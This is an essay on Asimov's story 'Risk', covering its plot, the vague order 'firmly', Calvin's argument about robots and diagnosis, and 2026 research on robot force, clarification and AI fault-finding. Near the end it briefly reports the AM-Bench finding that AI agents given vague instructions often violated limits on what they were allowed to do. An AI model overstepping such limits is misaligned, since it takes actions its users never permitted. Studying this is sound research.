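# Isaac Asimov's story "Risk" (1955) and its robot's literal obedience

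## The story and its background

"Risk" is a science fiction short story by the American writer Isaac Asimov about the first test of a spaceship meant to travel through hyperspace, a realm outside ordinary space where the speed of light is not a limit. The robot at the controls carries out its single order, but the ship does not move. Most of the story follows the engineer who has to go aboard and find out why, and the scientist who sends him without telling him her real reason.

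### The Three Laws and the setting

The pilot is a positronic robot, Asimov's name for a machine whose artificial brain has three rules built into it. Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third Law requires it to protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with the First or Second. Asimov recalls in *The Complete Robot* that he first set out the Three Laws in full in his 1942 story "Runaround".

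Asimov thought about robots as an engineer would. In *The Rest of the Robots*, Asimov (1964) describes growing tired, as a young reader in the 1930s, of stories in which robots rose up and destroyed their makers, as Frankenstein's monster had done. He preferred to think of a robot as another artifact, which would have safeguards just as knives have hilts and pressure cookers have safety valves. He did not expect the safeguards to be perfect, and wrote that safety sometimes falls short because of limits in the universe or in "the nature of the human mind".

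In the stories, a company called U.S. Robots and Mechanical Men makes robots and leases them to customers, but never sells them. At the time of "Risk", the law still keeps robots off Earth, so they work in space. Susan Calvin is the company's chief robopsychologist, a specialist in how robot minds behave. *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950) dates both her birth and the company's founding to 1982. She appears in ten of the stories in *The Complete Robot*, where Asimov remarks that she "beats the men at their own game", a description that fits the ending of "Risk".

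"Risk" is set at Hyper Base, a research station inside a hollowed-out asteroid, where scientists are trying to make hyperspace travel work. Asimov had used the setting before in "Little Lost Robot" (1947), in which a young engineer named Gerald Black loses his temper with a robot and tells it to get lost. The robot hides among dozens of others that look exactly like it, and Calvin has to work out which one it is. Blum (2016), in *Robots, Slaves, and the Paradox of the Human Condition*, discusses how odd this order is, since hiding in a crowd of similar robots is an excellent way for a robot to lose itself. The robot takes Black's words literally, without considering what he wanted. In "Risk", Black still resents Calvin for the way she questioned him about the incident.

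### Publication

*Astounding Science Fiction* published "Risk" in May 1955, under editor John W. Campbell, Jr., and TV Tropes' *Risk* also lists a printing in the magazine's British edition that October. The story came five years too late for *I, Robot*, the 1950 collection of the best-known early robot stories. Asimov included it in *The Rest of the Robots* in 1964 and *The Complete Robot* in 1982. Author Wars' *Risk*, a bibliographic record, also lists a paperback selection from the 1964 book that Pyramid published in 1966.

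In a headnote in the 1964 collection, Asimov calls "Risk" the later robot story "most closely bound to *I, Robot*" because it is a sequel to "Little Lost Robot". He explains that the robot and the problem are new, but the setting, the human characters and the research project are the same.

### The plot

The story opens on the day of the test. The authorities have closed off space for ten thousand miles around Hyper Base. The experimental ship, the Parsec, stands on a small asteroid a hundred miles away, with only the robot aboard. Black watches from a gallery and grows more irritable as he explains the project to a reporter, Nigel Ronson.

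Black recalls that the base first sent a piece of iron wire through hyperspace, and it came back as iron filings. White mice came back as mincemeat. This happened because the hyperfield, which carries an object through hyperspace, was acting on different parts of the object at very slightly different times. After six months of work removed lags as small as a ten-thousandth of a second, the mice came back whole but mindless. They sit still and eat only when force-fed. A chimpanzee came back able to do very little except crawl and whine, and someone shot it.

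A robot is in the pilot's seat because nobody knows what hyperspace does to a mind. Mayer Schloss, the scientist in charge, hopes that a positronic brain can at least be analyzed mathematically when it returns. Black thinks the comparison is worthless, since a robot's brain is metal and a human's is living cells, and he fears that the base will rely on it to send men next. Calvin also has doubts, and her company had warned Schloss that it could not guarantee any conclusions about human brains drawn from what happened to a robot's.

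The robot's only task is to pull a control bar towards itself and hold it there. The ship should then vanish, reappear near the star Sirius and return almost at once. When the time comes, the robot pulls the bar, but nothing happens.

An hour later Schloss and the commanding general, Richard Kallner, are close to panic, and Calvin cannot see why, since experiments do fail. Schloss explains that he suspects a small mechanical fault, perhaps a speck of dust in a relay, which may clear by itself at any moment. The Parsec would then jump with settings that were right only for its planned time of departure, and the solar system has since moved. New settings would take a week to calculate. A ship that jumped now might come out in the Andromeda nebula or the middle of the sun, and a few billion dollars of public money would be lost.

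Switching off the machinery is also dangerous, because a random attempt to do so would probably set off the jump. Somebody must first find the fault and then choose a safe way to disconnect the field.

Schloss proposes to send one of the base's Nestor robots, which know the engineering. Calvin insists on a man instead and asks for Black. When Black demands that a robot go, she tells him that the Nestors, at millions of dollars apiece, are too expensive to risk. He asks whether he is more expendable than a robot. "It comes to that, yes," she answers. If he refuses the assignment, he will face a court-martial and a prison on Mercury.

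Black goes partly because he is threatened with prison and fears looking like a coward, but mainly because he wants to come back sane and ruin Calvin, her company and its robots. The ship carrying him does not land, because the vibration might set off the Parsec, so he drops the last half mile alone in a spacesuit. At each stage of boarding, he checks the stars to see whether he is still in the solar system.

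Inside, he orders the robot to let go of the bar and stand up, but it does not move. He walks through the ship and finds nothing wrong. He knows a dozen ways to shut down the hyperfield, but any of them would be ruinous without some idea of where the fault is. He then suspects the robot, because Hyper Base had tested every part of the ship, down to the switches, but had left U.S. Robots to test the robot. He looks again at the robot's arms and sees that it has pulled hard enough to bend the bar, so the trigger on the bar no longer makes contact. He turns to a relay box within view of the camera, opens it, and stamps on the contents.

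People at the base welcome Black as a hero, and he immediately uses his new standing to summon Calvin, Schloss and Kallner to a meeting. He tells them that the robot was to blame, that he is resigning, and that he will let the people of Earth know that a man can now be sent into danger because a robot is too precious to lose. He has already promised Ronson something big. Many people on Earth already distrust robots, and Black expects the news to ruin U.S. Robots.

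### Calvin's deception

Calvin then tells Black that her real reason for refusing to send a robot was that nobody could have given it a precise enough order to find an unknown fault. She had chosen Black partly because he disliked robots and would have no illusions about them. His file recorded that he had objected to the experiment, which she counted in his favour although his superiors held it against him.

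Calvin talked about money to manage Black's fear. She had noticed how frightened he was of losing his mind, and judged that a man so frightened would search badly. So she let him believe that she valued a robot more than him, expecting this to make him angry, because an angry man "is never quite as afraid as he would be otherwise". His anger got him onto the ship, but it also nearly wrecked her company when he returned.

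The earlier scenes partly support Calvin's confession. When Schloss first suggests a Nestor, before Black has entered the room, she calls the idea foolish and does not mention its price. Cost comes up only after Black arrives. But she words her confession carefully. She says she let him think that cost was her "only motive", which leaves open whether it was one of several. She had also guessed that the robot might have caused the failure, since it was the only equipment Hyper Base had not tested, and she kept this from Black so as not to prejudice his search. Nothing in the story suggests that the threat of prison was a bluff.

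Black cannot answer her. He agrees to keep his job and to tell Ronson about his brave act instead of the scandal.

### A failure without a rebellion

In "Risk", a robot cripples a billion-dollar experiment by obeying an order to pull a bar, so it does not break the Second Law, on obedience. Asimov gives the robot no motive, hostile or protective, and, unlike most of his robots, it has no serial number or nickname. No human being was aboard for it to injure, and the Third Law, on self-protection, never comes into play.

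The one awkward moment is Black's arrival, when the robot ignores a direct order from a man who is plainly in danger. This seems to break the Second Law, and perhaps also the First, which forbids a robot to let a human being come to harm through inaction. Asimov briefly explains that the robot is stuck in the middle of an action that should have been over in an instant, and in that state it can receive no sensations. It cannot hear Black's order or detect his danger, so it "could not even respond to the First Law". A reader may find this explanation convenient, but it does establish that the robot has not weighed Black's order and rejected it.

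### Reception

Critics have mostly discussed the robot stories as a group and paid little attention to "Risk" itself. The most pointed verdict comes from Asimov Reviews, an online reader's guide, which calls it a "generally inferior sequel" to "Little Lost Robot". According to the guide, it is just as well that the story is not in *I, Robot*, because it contradicts "Escape!", a 1945 story in that book that the guide rates slightly higher. The contradiction is presumably over who first made hyperspace safe for people. In "Escape!", a thinking machine at U.S. Robots designs a ship that takes two men through hyperspace and brings them home sane, whereas in "Risk" the researchers at Hyper Base are still working on the problem and their mice come back mindless.

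Asimov Reviews mainly objects to the ending, in which a short explanation from Calvin disposes of the fury Black has felt toward her from the start and that has built throughout the story. The guide finds this unbelievable in any human being. Black's change of heart is a little more qualified than the complaint suggests, since he agrees "slowly, reluctantly" and shakes hands with Kallner and Schloss with some reserve. But the guide is right about the speed of the change, because Black suggests that Calvin deserves the publicity moments after promising to drive her company out of the solar system. The guide is less demanding about Calvin's argument and takes it as clear that a robot could not have done the job.

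Complaints about Asimov's storytelling have a longer history. Joseph Patrouch's 1974 book on the subject, *The Science Fiction of Isaac Asimov*, is extremely detailed and often disapproving, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Patrouch, Joseph F, Jr*, but does little to explain what Asimov did well. Asimov does not seem to have ranked "Risk" among his best stories. His favourite Susan Calvin story, according to EBSCO, was "Galley Slave" (1957).

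The critic James Gunn proposed in 1982 that the robot stories are best read as variations on a theme, "the ambiguity in the Three Laws". The Daily Omnivore's *Three Laws of Robotics* (2012) quotes the remark, which suits many of the stories well. "Little Lost Robot", for example, depends on a First Law with half its wording removed. "Risk" fits the description only loosely, because the Laws cause no problems in it and the ambiguity is in an ordinary instruction that an engineer might have given to anyone.

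## Why the order to pull "firmly" failed

Black has memorized the robot's only order: "Seize the bar with a firm grip. Pull it towards you firmly. Firmly!" The robot must then keep its hold until the control board shows that it has passed through hyperspace on the way out and again on the way back. Black calls the order short and sweet, and even in the silent ship he thinks it leaves no room for misunderstanding.

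### How the bar bent

To start the ship, the pilot pulls back a bar, which brings a trigger almost into place. Heat from the pilot's hands then curls the trigger the last small distance, until it makes contact and starts the hyperfield. Cold metal hands would not work, so the robot's hands are heated to 37 degrees Celsius, and a thermometer on the control board shows their temperature.

Nobody took the same care over the robot's strength. According to Black, the robot is easily ten times as strong as the ordinary person the bar was designed for. Its pull bent the bar, which moved the trigger slightly out of position. The robot's warm hands still curled the trigger as planned, but it did not reach the contact.

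This explanation is only Black's theory. Schloss points out that nobody has checked it and wants to send a party to the ship, but the story ends before anyone goes. Still, Calvin accepts it at once, and Asimov gives readers no reason to doubt it.

### Firm by whose standard?

"Firmly" is vague because it sets no exact amount and depends on a standard the speaker has not stated. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993), an article for computing professionals, cites it as an example of ambiguity. The people at Hyper Base presumably meant a pull that would be firm for a human pilot. If the robot judged firmness by its own strength, it would have pulled about ten times as hard. Calvin later puts the right force at fifty-five pounds (about 245 newtons), which would make the robot's pull about 550 pounds, though Asimov never gives the actual figure.

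People also differ over how much force such words imply. For *Cross-modality Force and Language Embeddings for Natural Human-Robot Communication* (2025), Tejwani, Velazquez and colleagues asked ten people to move a robot arm to match short phrases, such as "smoothly right". Each person acted out 42 phrases while a sensor recorded the force, and the force for the same phrase could differ remarkably from one person to the next. To allow for differences in strength, the researchers rescaled each force F to (F − minimum) / (maximum − minimum), which places a word somewhere between a weak push and a strong one. Converting the word back into newtons requires choosing whose minimum and maximum to use. The Parsec's bar could take a pull if "firmly" were scaled to a human's range, but it would bend if the word were scaled to the robot's.

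The right force also depends on the object. In *Tactile-VLA*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm with touch sensors to unplug a USB connector and insert it in another socket. The robot learned from 100 demonstrations labelled "softly" and 100 labelled "hard". It then pushed with 0.51 newtons when told to work softly and 2.57 when told to work hard. (A newton is roughly the weight of a small apple.) For "firmly", a word not in the demonstrations, it used 1.98 newtons.

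The same robot had learned to plug in a charger from demonstrations that included no force words. It pushed the charger with 4.68 newtons when told to do so "softly" and 9.13 newtons when told "hard". Even the "softly" force was nearly twice what it used for "hard" on the USB connector. So the robot had learned to rank the words from soft to hard and could apply that ranking to another task, but it had not learned a fixed force for each word. Two comparison models without the touch system pushed about equally hard whichever adverb they were given. Choosing a suitable force was not enough for success, since the touch-equipped robot completed only 35 percent of its USB attempts, against 90 percent with the charger.

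In *Tabero*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set their own standard for "firmly" with a simulated gripper. They labelled grips at its default stiffness "firmly" and "tightly", and grips at a tenth of that stiffness "gently" and "softly". The trained robot then gripped with an average of 32.4 newtons for the first pair of words and 3.7 for the second. For "forcefully", which was not in its training, it used only 18.1 newtons, although most English speakers would probably expect at least as much force as for "firmly". The robot's standard for "firmly" came from a machine's default settings, which is much the same mistake that Black describes on the Parsec.

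The order also repeats "firmly", which Black thinks made matters worse. People repeat an instruction either because it is important or because they want more of something. An order's importance strongly affects how Asimov's robots act. In "Runaround", a robot circles a danger because a weak order to approach it exactly balances a strong drive to protect itself. But in "Risk" no other Law competes with the order, so making it more binding would have changed nothing. The robot seems to have taken the repetition as a demand for more force instead. The robot that Huang and colleagues trained similarly used more force, 2.94 newtons, when told to push "harder", another word it had not met in training. Asimov leaves open whether a single "firmly" would have bent the bar.

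### An order with no way out

The last part of the order has a different fault. It applies until the robot receives a report of two passages through hyperspace. Black expected the robot to hold the bar for only an instant after the jump began, but the report will never come if the ship doesn't leave. He realizes that the robot will stay at the bar until the ship jumps or the robot runs out of power.

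Holding on probably prolonged the danger as well, because the robot's warm hands kept the trigger curled, close to a contact it had only just missed. If the robot had let go after ten seconds, the trigger would presumably have cooled and moved away.

Clarke discusses a similar problem with orders to wait, using another Asimov story in which someone forbids a robot to move, speak or hear until it hears its name again. A person told to do absolutely nothing until called would still attend to bodily needs and recognize "additional terminating events", such as a change that made the call impossible. Clarke expects a robot to take the order more literally and suspend most of its functions, unless it can work out the order's limits. If nothing had happened after a minute, most human pilots on the Parsec would have let go of the bar, or at least called the base, with hardly any thought.

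Clarke also remarks that Asimov does not seem to have explored whether the Three Laws still work in a waiting robot. If they do not, an attacker could disable a robot guard by telling it to wait. "Risk" comes close to this case, since the robot at the bar cannot respond even to the First Law.

The stop condition does not explain why the robot failed to obey Black's command to release the bar, because that command was a new order. Asimov separately explains that the frozen robot can sense nothing, but this is a little awkward, since such a robot could not read the control board either. It might have gone on holding the bar even if the board's report had come.

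### Was the robot too literal?

The order to pull "firmly" did not specify a force, so the robot had none to take literally. A pull of fifty-five pounds would have obeyed the order just as well as the pull that bent the bar. The robot had to choose a force itself, and it chose one that did not suit the equipment. Its endless hold on the bar can fairly be called too literal, like the obedience of the robot that Black once told to get lost.

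Clarke goes further and calls it naive to assume that any message has a literal meaning, because meaning depends on both the speaker's context and the listener's. He concludes that robots must use judgment to understand orders at all. This seems too strong for the stop condition, whose meaning is clear enough even though its consequences were bad. But it is right about "firmly". The order to pull was under-specified, meaning it left open something its success depended on.

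### Black's diagnosis and Calvin's

Black and Calvin agree about what happened to the bar but not about who was at fault. Black blames U.S. Robots for making the robot "better than a man". He argues that a robot with only a man's strength would have succeeded, and he takes the accident as a sign that the whole idea of robots has failed. Calvin blames the people who gave the order. She insists that the robot had adequate understanding as well as brute force, and that the problem was the "foolish adverb". She says all would have been well if the men had told it to apply a pull of fifty-five pounds.

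Neither is a neutral judge, since Black wants to ruin the company and Calvin works for it. Black is right that a robot this strong was a bad match for a bar designed for people. But strength alone did not bend the bar, because a strong robot can pull gently. Calvin is right that giving the force as a number would have been safer than saying "firmly". Her claim about the robot's understanding is harder to accept, because a robot that understood what the bar was for would have had a good reason not to bend it. In "Lenny", a 1958 story in the same collection, a robot breaks a man's arm while warding off a mock punch. Calvin explains that the robot could not know its own strength because its brain was damaged, but she cannot give that explanation for the robot pilot of the Parsec.

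A pull of fifty-five pounds would probably have saved the bar, but it would not have fixed the stop condition, which neither of them mentions. If the robot had pulled correctly and a speck of dust had then jammed a relay, as Schloss feared, the robot would have held on indefinitely, and the ship might still have jumped at any moment with the wrong settings.

Calvin's remedy also depends on foresight. She names the amount of force only after Black has explained the failure. Before the test, someone would have had to realize that the force mattered and find out how much the bar could take. People can easily think of one such detail and miss another. Someone noticed that a robot's hands would be colder than a person's and chose an exact temperature to heat them to, but nobody seems to have considered that its arms would be stronger.

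### Other ways to save the test

U.S. Robots could have built a force limit into the robot so that the order didn't need to include a number, but someone would still have had to choose a limit that suited the bar. *FORTH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of controlling a robot's grip on a hollow box that starts to deform permanently at about 2.8 newtons. One controller tightened the grip steadily towards a cap of 22 newtons and crushed the box. The other tightened it only when it detected the box slipping, peaked at 0.77 newtons and left the box intact. The comparison used a single run of each controller, and the cap was almost eight times what the box could bear, so a lower cap might also have worked. Li and colleagues recommend keeping a fixed cap even when the robot can sense slipping.

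Feedback from the bar would have let the robot find the right force. It could have pulled until the bar reached its position and then stopped, or eased off when the metal began to give. But it would have needed to know which signals to watch and what they meant. Huang and colleagues taught one version of their robot to reason about failed attempts to wipe a whiteboard, including cases in which it had pressed too lightly. When this robot first tried to wipe chalk off a blackboard, it used 3.5 newtons, recognized that this had failed and raised the force to 6.7. It succeeded in 80 percent of its blackboard trials, compared with 15 percent for the version without this reasoning. Pressing harder is a good response when chalk won't come off, but a robot that responded the same way when the Parsec failed to move would have pulled even harder on a bar that was already bent.

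A rehearsal would have required the least foresight. Asimov mentions no test of the robot on the ship's own bar. A single practice pull with the hyperfield disconnected would have bent the bar in front of the engineers, even if none of them had thought about force. It might also have exposed the faulty stop condition, because without a jump there would have been no report of two passages, and the engineers would have seen the robot keep holding the bar.

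The robot could also have asked how firmly to pull. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of AI agents that write software, proposes that a useful question should concern something that affects success and be one the user can answer. A question about force would have met both conditions if the engineers knew, or could measure, how much force the bar could withstand.

Getting a robot to ask for clarification is harder. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), Yeke, Temirel and colleagues gave AI models pictures of real scenes with 6,069 instructions that a robot should question or decline, such as "Move that over there" with nothing to indicate what or where. Google's Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, a model that plans robots' actions, questioned or declined only 16.5 percent of them. Better prompting raised this to as much as 93.6 percent, but the test included no instructions that the model should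 simply have followed, so the figure does not show whether it would also start questioning clear orders. *CLEAT* (2026) tests both for failing to question vague instructions and for questioning clear ones, using written instructions and no robot. An agent trained to ask questions did so for 85.6 percent of the vague instructions, and it judged correctly whether to ask in about 84 percent of all cases.

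Unstated limits may be the hardest gaps to fill by asking. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one behind the USB experiment) tested AI agents on 48 computer tasks over 20,160 runs. Each task had one complete version and six with vague or missing information. When the limits on what an agent could do were vague or missing, the rate of finished tasks fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but compliance with the limits fell by 73 points. The researchers estimated that full answers to the agents' questions would have rescued some unfinished work but left most of the violations in place. An agent that does not suspect a limit has little reason to ask about it. Similarly, a robot that did not know the bar could bend would have had no reason to ask how firmly to pull.

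## Calvin's argument that a robot cannot be told to find a fault

Calvin explains why she would not send a robot to the Parsec only after Black has come back. Her argument has four steps:

1. A robot's mind is finite, and a specialist can calculate it "to the last decimal", so a robot has no ingenuity.
2. A robot can follow a precise order, but if the order is imprecise, it cannot correct its own mistake until someone gives it further orders.
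3. A precise order to repair a machine has to name the fault.
4. Nobody at Hyper Base knew what the fault was.

That left only "Find out what's wrong", which Calvin tells Black is an order for a man, not a robot. She adds that the human brain is beyond calculation, "so far at least".

Black cannot refute Calvin's argument, but every step is open to question, and even the fourth is a little overstated. Calvin privately guessed that the robot pilot was to blame, and that guess would have been enough for her to order a second robot to examine the pilot and its grip on the bar before anything else.

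### Can a calculable mind be ingenious?

Calvin's first step resembles a remark that Ada Lovelace made in 1843 about the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's unfinished mechanical computer. Lovelace wrote that the engine could not originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Turing (1950) replied to her in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He agreed that Lovelace had no evidence of a machine originating anything, but argued that this did not show that no machine could.

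He then took up the related claim that a machine can never surprise anyone. Machines often surprised him, he wrote, because he tended to hurriedly work out what they would do and get it wrong. People who think this is impossible assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it.

The Parsec is a good example of Turing's point. Calvin's job is to calculate robot minds, her company built and tested the pilot, and Black knew the order by heart. The robot's mind could be calculated, but nobody had worked out in advance that the robot would bend the bar. When Black asks Calvin whether she had guessed how the robot went wrong, she admits that she had not.

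A machine can surprise people without being ingenious, as the bent bar surprised everyone without helping anyone. Turing expected a critic to object that his surprise did the machine no credit, and he answered that being surprised by a person or a book takes just as much creative thought. His answer doesn't prove that machines are ingenious, but it does show that Calvin can't infer a lack of ingenuity from the fact that a robot follows instructions. A chess program can beat the people who wrote it even though its every move follows from its code.

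Calvin's qualification about the human brain further weakens her first step. Turing considered the argument that people cannot be machines because no set of rules covers everything they should do, such as how a driver should respond if a red and a green light come on together. He replied that people might still obey laws of behaviour that nobody has found, and that no amount of searching would prove there were none. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its next answer from the earlier ones. Even a simple machine can therefore seem as impossible to calculate as a brain to someone who sees only its answers.

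If scientists did manage to calculate the human brain, engineers would still be able to find faults. A human could therefore be ingenious even with a calculated brain, so Calvin needs some other reason for denying ingenuity to a robot.

### Ingenious machines in other Asimov stories

Two earlier stories suggest that some of Asimov's robots have plenty of ingenuity. In "Little Lost Robot", Black's order to get lost was very imprecise, and the robot chose its own way of carrying it out. It then outwitted Calvin in several tests. In one, she placed a man in apparent danger behind what the robots believed were deadly electric cables, expecting the ordinary robots to rush to him anyway. None of them moved, because the hidden robot had already persuaded the rest that dying on the way would save nobody.

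That robot was an NS-2, or Nestor, the same model that Schloss proposes to send to the Parsec. Calvin could reply that its makers had weakened this robot's First Law. That may explain why it was willing to deceive people, but it hardly explains its skill at deceiving them.

"Escape!" is an even clearer counterexample. The Brain, the machine that designs the hyperspace ship, solves a problem that had wrecked a rival company's machine. Nobody could have told the Brain precisely what to build, since nobody knew how to build it. Neither story proves that an ordinary Nestor could have saved the Parsec, because the Brain is exceptional and Asimov did not keep the series strictly consistent. But Calvin played a leading part in both episodes, so her claim that robots have no ingenuity at all is odd.

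### A precise procedure for an unknown fault

The third step, that a precise order must name the fault, is the weakest. *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) sets out a general method for finding the faulty part of a system when nobody knows in advance which part it is. The method starts with a description of how each part behaves when it is working, together with an observation that conflicts with what the whole system should have done.

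Reiter's method does not need a list of the ways parts can fail. This would have been a great help at Hyper Base, where Schloss fears a speck of dust, a spot of grease, a moment's expansion from heat or "a hundred other things". An inspector using the method would not have to think of any of these causes, because the method treats a relay with dust in it as a relay that does not pass on its signal.

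Reiter writes SD for the system description, OBS for the observation and AB(c) for the statement that part c is abnormal. A diagnosis is a set of parts, Δ, that one can assume to be abnormal, with all the others normal, without contradicting the description or the observation. In symbols, the following must be consistent:

SD ∪ OBS ∪ {AB(c) : c ∈ Δ} ∪ {¬AB(c) : c ∉ Δ}

The set must also be minimal, so that no smaller selection from the same parts would do.

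A simplified Parsec has four parts in a chain. When someone pulls a working bar, it brings the trigger into position. A working trigger that is warm and in position touches the contact. A working relay then passes the signal to the motor, and a working motor makes the ship jump. The robot pulled the bar with warm hands and the ship stayed where it was, so at least one of the four parts has failed. Two further observations, which an inspector could make just by looking, narrow the possibilities:

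| What the inspector knows | Parts that cannot all be working | Diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| The robot pulled the bar with warm hands, and the ship did not jump | {bar, trigger, relay, motor} | {bar}, {trigger}, {relay}, {motor} |
| The trigger is also not touching the contact | {bar, trigger} | {bar}, {trigger} |
| The trigger is also out of position | {bar} | {bar} |

A conflict set, in Reiter's terms, is a group of parts that cannot all be working. He proved that the diagnoses are the minimal sets that include at least one part from every conflict set. This is obvious in the Parsec's chain, but it becomes useful when a system misbehaves in more than one way. Reiter's example is a circuit of five logic gates with two wrong outputs. One output shows that gates X1 and X2 cannot both be working, and the other shows that X1, A2 and O1 cannot all be working. So either X1 alone has failed, or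 X2 has failed along with A2 or O1.

Reiter's method describes systems in first-order logic, a formal language so general that no algorithm can decide, for every description written in it, whether that description is consistent. This problem does not arise for many practical systems, including circuits of switches. Reiter's original algorithm could also miss some diagnoses, and Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson published a corrected version.

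Hyper Base could therefore have given a Nestor a precise order without knowing the fault. The robot would list every set of parts whose failure could explain what it saw, make whichever safe observation ruled out the most sets, and repeat this until one set was left. Black knows the ship's wiring diagrams by heart and the Nestors know the engineering, so the base had the knowledge this requires.

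Black takes a shortcut by suspecting the one part that Hyper Base had not tested. Reiter's definition treats all single-part diagnoses alike, whereas Black ranks them by each part's history. Calvin had used the same clue without leaving the base. Anyone could give a robot the rule "Suspect first whatever nobody here has tested", but it is fallible because a part can pass every test and fail the next day. The harder step came afterwards, when Black looked at the robot's arms and realized what they had done to the bar.

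### What a checklist could miss

Calvin's case is stronger than she makes it sound. A procedure like Reiter's can find faults only in the parts on its list, and the list above leaves out the robot, so the procedure identifies the bar as the fault. If the engineers had only replaced the bar, the robot would have bent the new one too.

Adding the robot to the list of suspects helps, but the same observations then leave two diagnoses, {robot} and {bar}, and someone would have to find out whether the robot pulled too hard or the bar was weak. Calvin blames the adverb "firmly" in the robot's order. That word is not a part of the ship, so an inspector would find it only if someone had thought to put the order on the list.

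In Reiter's theory, if every part on the list works and the ship still does not behave as described, no diagnosis exists. The inspector then knows that the description is wrong, but not what is missing from it. On the Parsec, the inspector would never have received this warning, because the bar really was bent.

Still, the short list would have been enough to save the ship. Black needed to know only roughly where the fault lay to choose a safe way to shut down the hyperfield. He could probably have chosen one after finding that the trigger was not touching the contact, even if he never worked out why.

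A second defence of Calvin is harder to answer. Reiter's definition does not account for the risk of making an observation, and on the Parsec a wrong move could lose the ship. Opening the outer lock draws power from the ship's reactor. Opening the inner lock slightly lowers the air pressure, to which at least one component is sensitive. Black considers each danger, sees that he cannot work out the risk without knowing the fault, and goes ahead with a sigh. A robot ordered to take no risks might have stopped at the first door, but without that order it might have started unplugging things. Somebody had to judge which risks were worth taking, and it is difficult to see how Schloss could have written that judgment down in advance.

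Black's judgment is imperfect, however. He shouts at the robot and only then worries about the vibrations in the air. He has to suppress an urge to tear at the machinery at random. When he stamps on the relay box, he is relying on an unchecked theory, and Schloss later tells him that this was imprudent.

The second step of Calvin's argument, that a robot cannot correct a mistake without further orders, also matters less than it seems, because the engineers could have sent further orders. The ship had a camera in the pilot room and a working radio with its beam already pointed at Hyper Base. A Nestor could have described what it saw and touched nothing until the engineers had discussed it and replied. Black, by contrast, switched off his suit radio soon after landing so that nobody could distract him.

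### How AI does with unknown faults in 2026

"Find out what's wrong" is now an ordinary instruction for an AI system. Researchers test how well systems follow it using failures in large web services, which consist of many small programs that call one another. When one program fails, others often fail with it, and the task, which engineers call root cause analysis, is to find where the trouble began.

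Early results were consistent with Calvin's argument. OpenRCA is a public set of 335 real failures with 68 gigabytes of records. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) reports that the best of the first models to attempt it solved only about 11 percent of the failures, even with an agent built for the purpose.

*How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026) examines how such an agent fails. The OpenRCA agent, using GPT-5.2, now an old model, often did not examine all the files and tended to settle on the first anomaly it detected. The researchers then built their own system and gave it rules drawn from an analysis of its past failures. On a separate installation, the share of cases it solved completely rose from 14 to 36 percent. It also solved more cases when they removed a fixed five-step procedure from its instructions, although the differences were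 small enough to be due to chance. Knowing how particular faults show up in the records seems to have helped more than following a prescribed order of work.

Newer models do much better. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two approaches on 90 failures from eight public collections. In the first approach, three simple set-ups let the AI model choose all its own steps. In one, OpenAI's coding agent Codex received the records, a statement of the task and a few rules, such as not changing the data. In the second approach, five published agents followed procedures that their designers had partly fixed in advance.

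With three mid-tier models, the simple set-ups ranked the right culprit first in 65 to 77 percent of cases on average, compared with 16 to 53 percent for the agents with fixed procedures. Random guessing would score 5.5 percent. The best single run, by Codex with the stronger model GPT-6.1 Sol, reached 88.9 percent and took less than five minutes per case. These scores are not directly comparable with those on OpenRCA, which can also ask for the reason and time of the failure.

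In one case, an online shop's inventory service had become unreachable. The service reported no errors because no requests were reaching it, while the shopping cart that depended on it produced hundreds. Codex, one of the simple set-ups, compared all the components before and during the failure, read the logs and identified the inventory service as the source. One of the published agents chose a general procedure that had no step for reading logs, and wrongly identified the cart as the source. Another simple set-up wrote a faulty database query halfway through its investigation, corrected it without help and reached the right answer.

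This is nearly the opposite of what Calvin's argument predicts. The vague order worked better than the detailed one because the people who wrote the detailed one had not foreseen this kind of failure. Bi and colleagues note that they have not proved the fixed steps caused the lower scores, since they did not retest an agent with the steps removed. But their results refute the claim that only a person can act on "Find out what's wrong", and the corrected query is a small exception to the claim that a machine cannot correct its own mistake.

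The test does not address Calvin's stronger arguments. Every system received a list of suspects, and the researchers excluded any case in which the culprit was missing from the data. Reading records is also safe, whereas an inspector on the Parsec could have launched the ship by opening a door. Reliability would have mattered there too, since a mistake might have left no second chance. Codex with the weaker model GPT-6 Luna solved 62, 69 and 76 percent of the cases in three runs, and it got about a third of the cases right in some runs and wrong in others. With Sol, the share of cases with inconsistent results fell to 7 or 8 percent.

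AI systems have also found flaws that nobody had reported. On October 21, 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind about 70 percent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that AI found them first, and OpenAI says attackers had not yet discovered them. Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, ranks the finding among the most consequential security discoveries by AI so far.

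Calvin had asked how anyone could send a robot "to find a flaw in a mechanism" without knowing anything about the flaw. The PHP audits are a direct answer, and a harder case than hers, because people at Hyper Base knew that something had failed. But people worked with the machines. According to EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Research Identified One of Two Critical PHP Flaws* (2026), the security company Calif found one of the flaws using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and outside experts emphasized the importance of human judgment and guidance. Researchers can also test a suspected software flaw on a spare copy, whereas Hyper Base had only one Parsec.

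Current models still fall short of people in judgment. The research group Epoch AI has tested them on its own everyday work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades them by the standards it applies to its staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models scored 65 percent on average in October 2026. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of capabilities, met the standard for an employee on any task.

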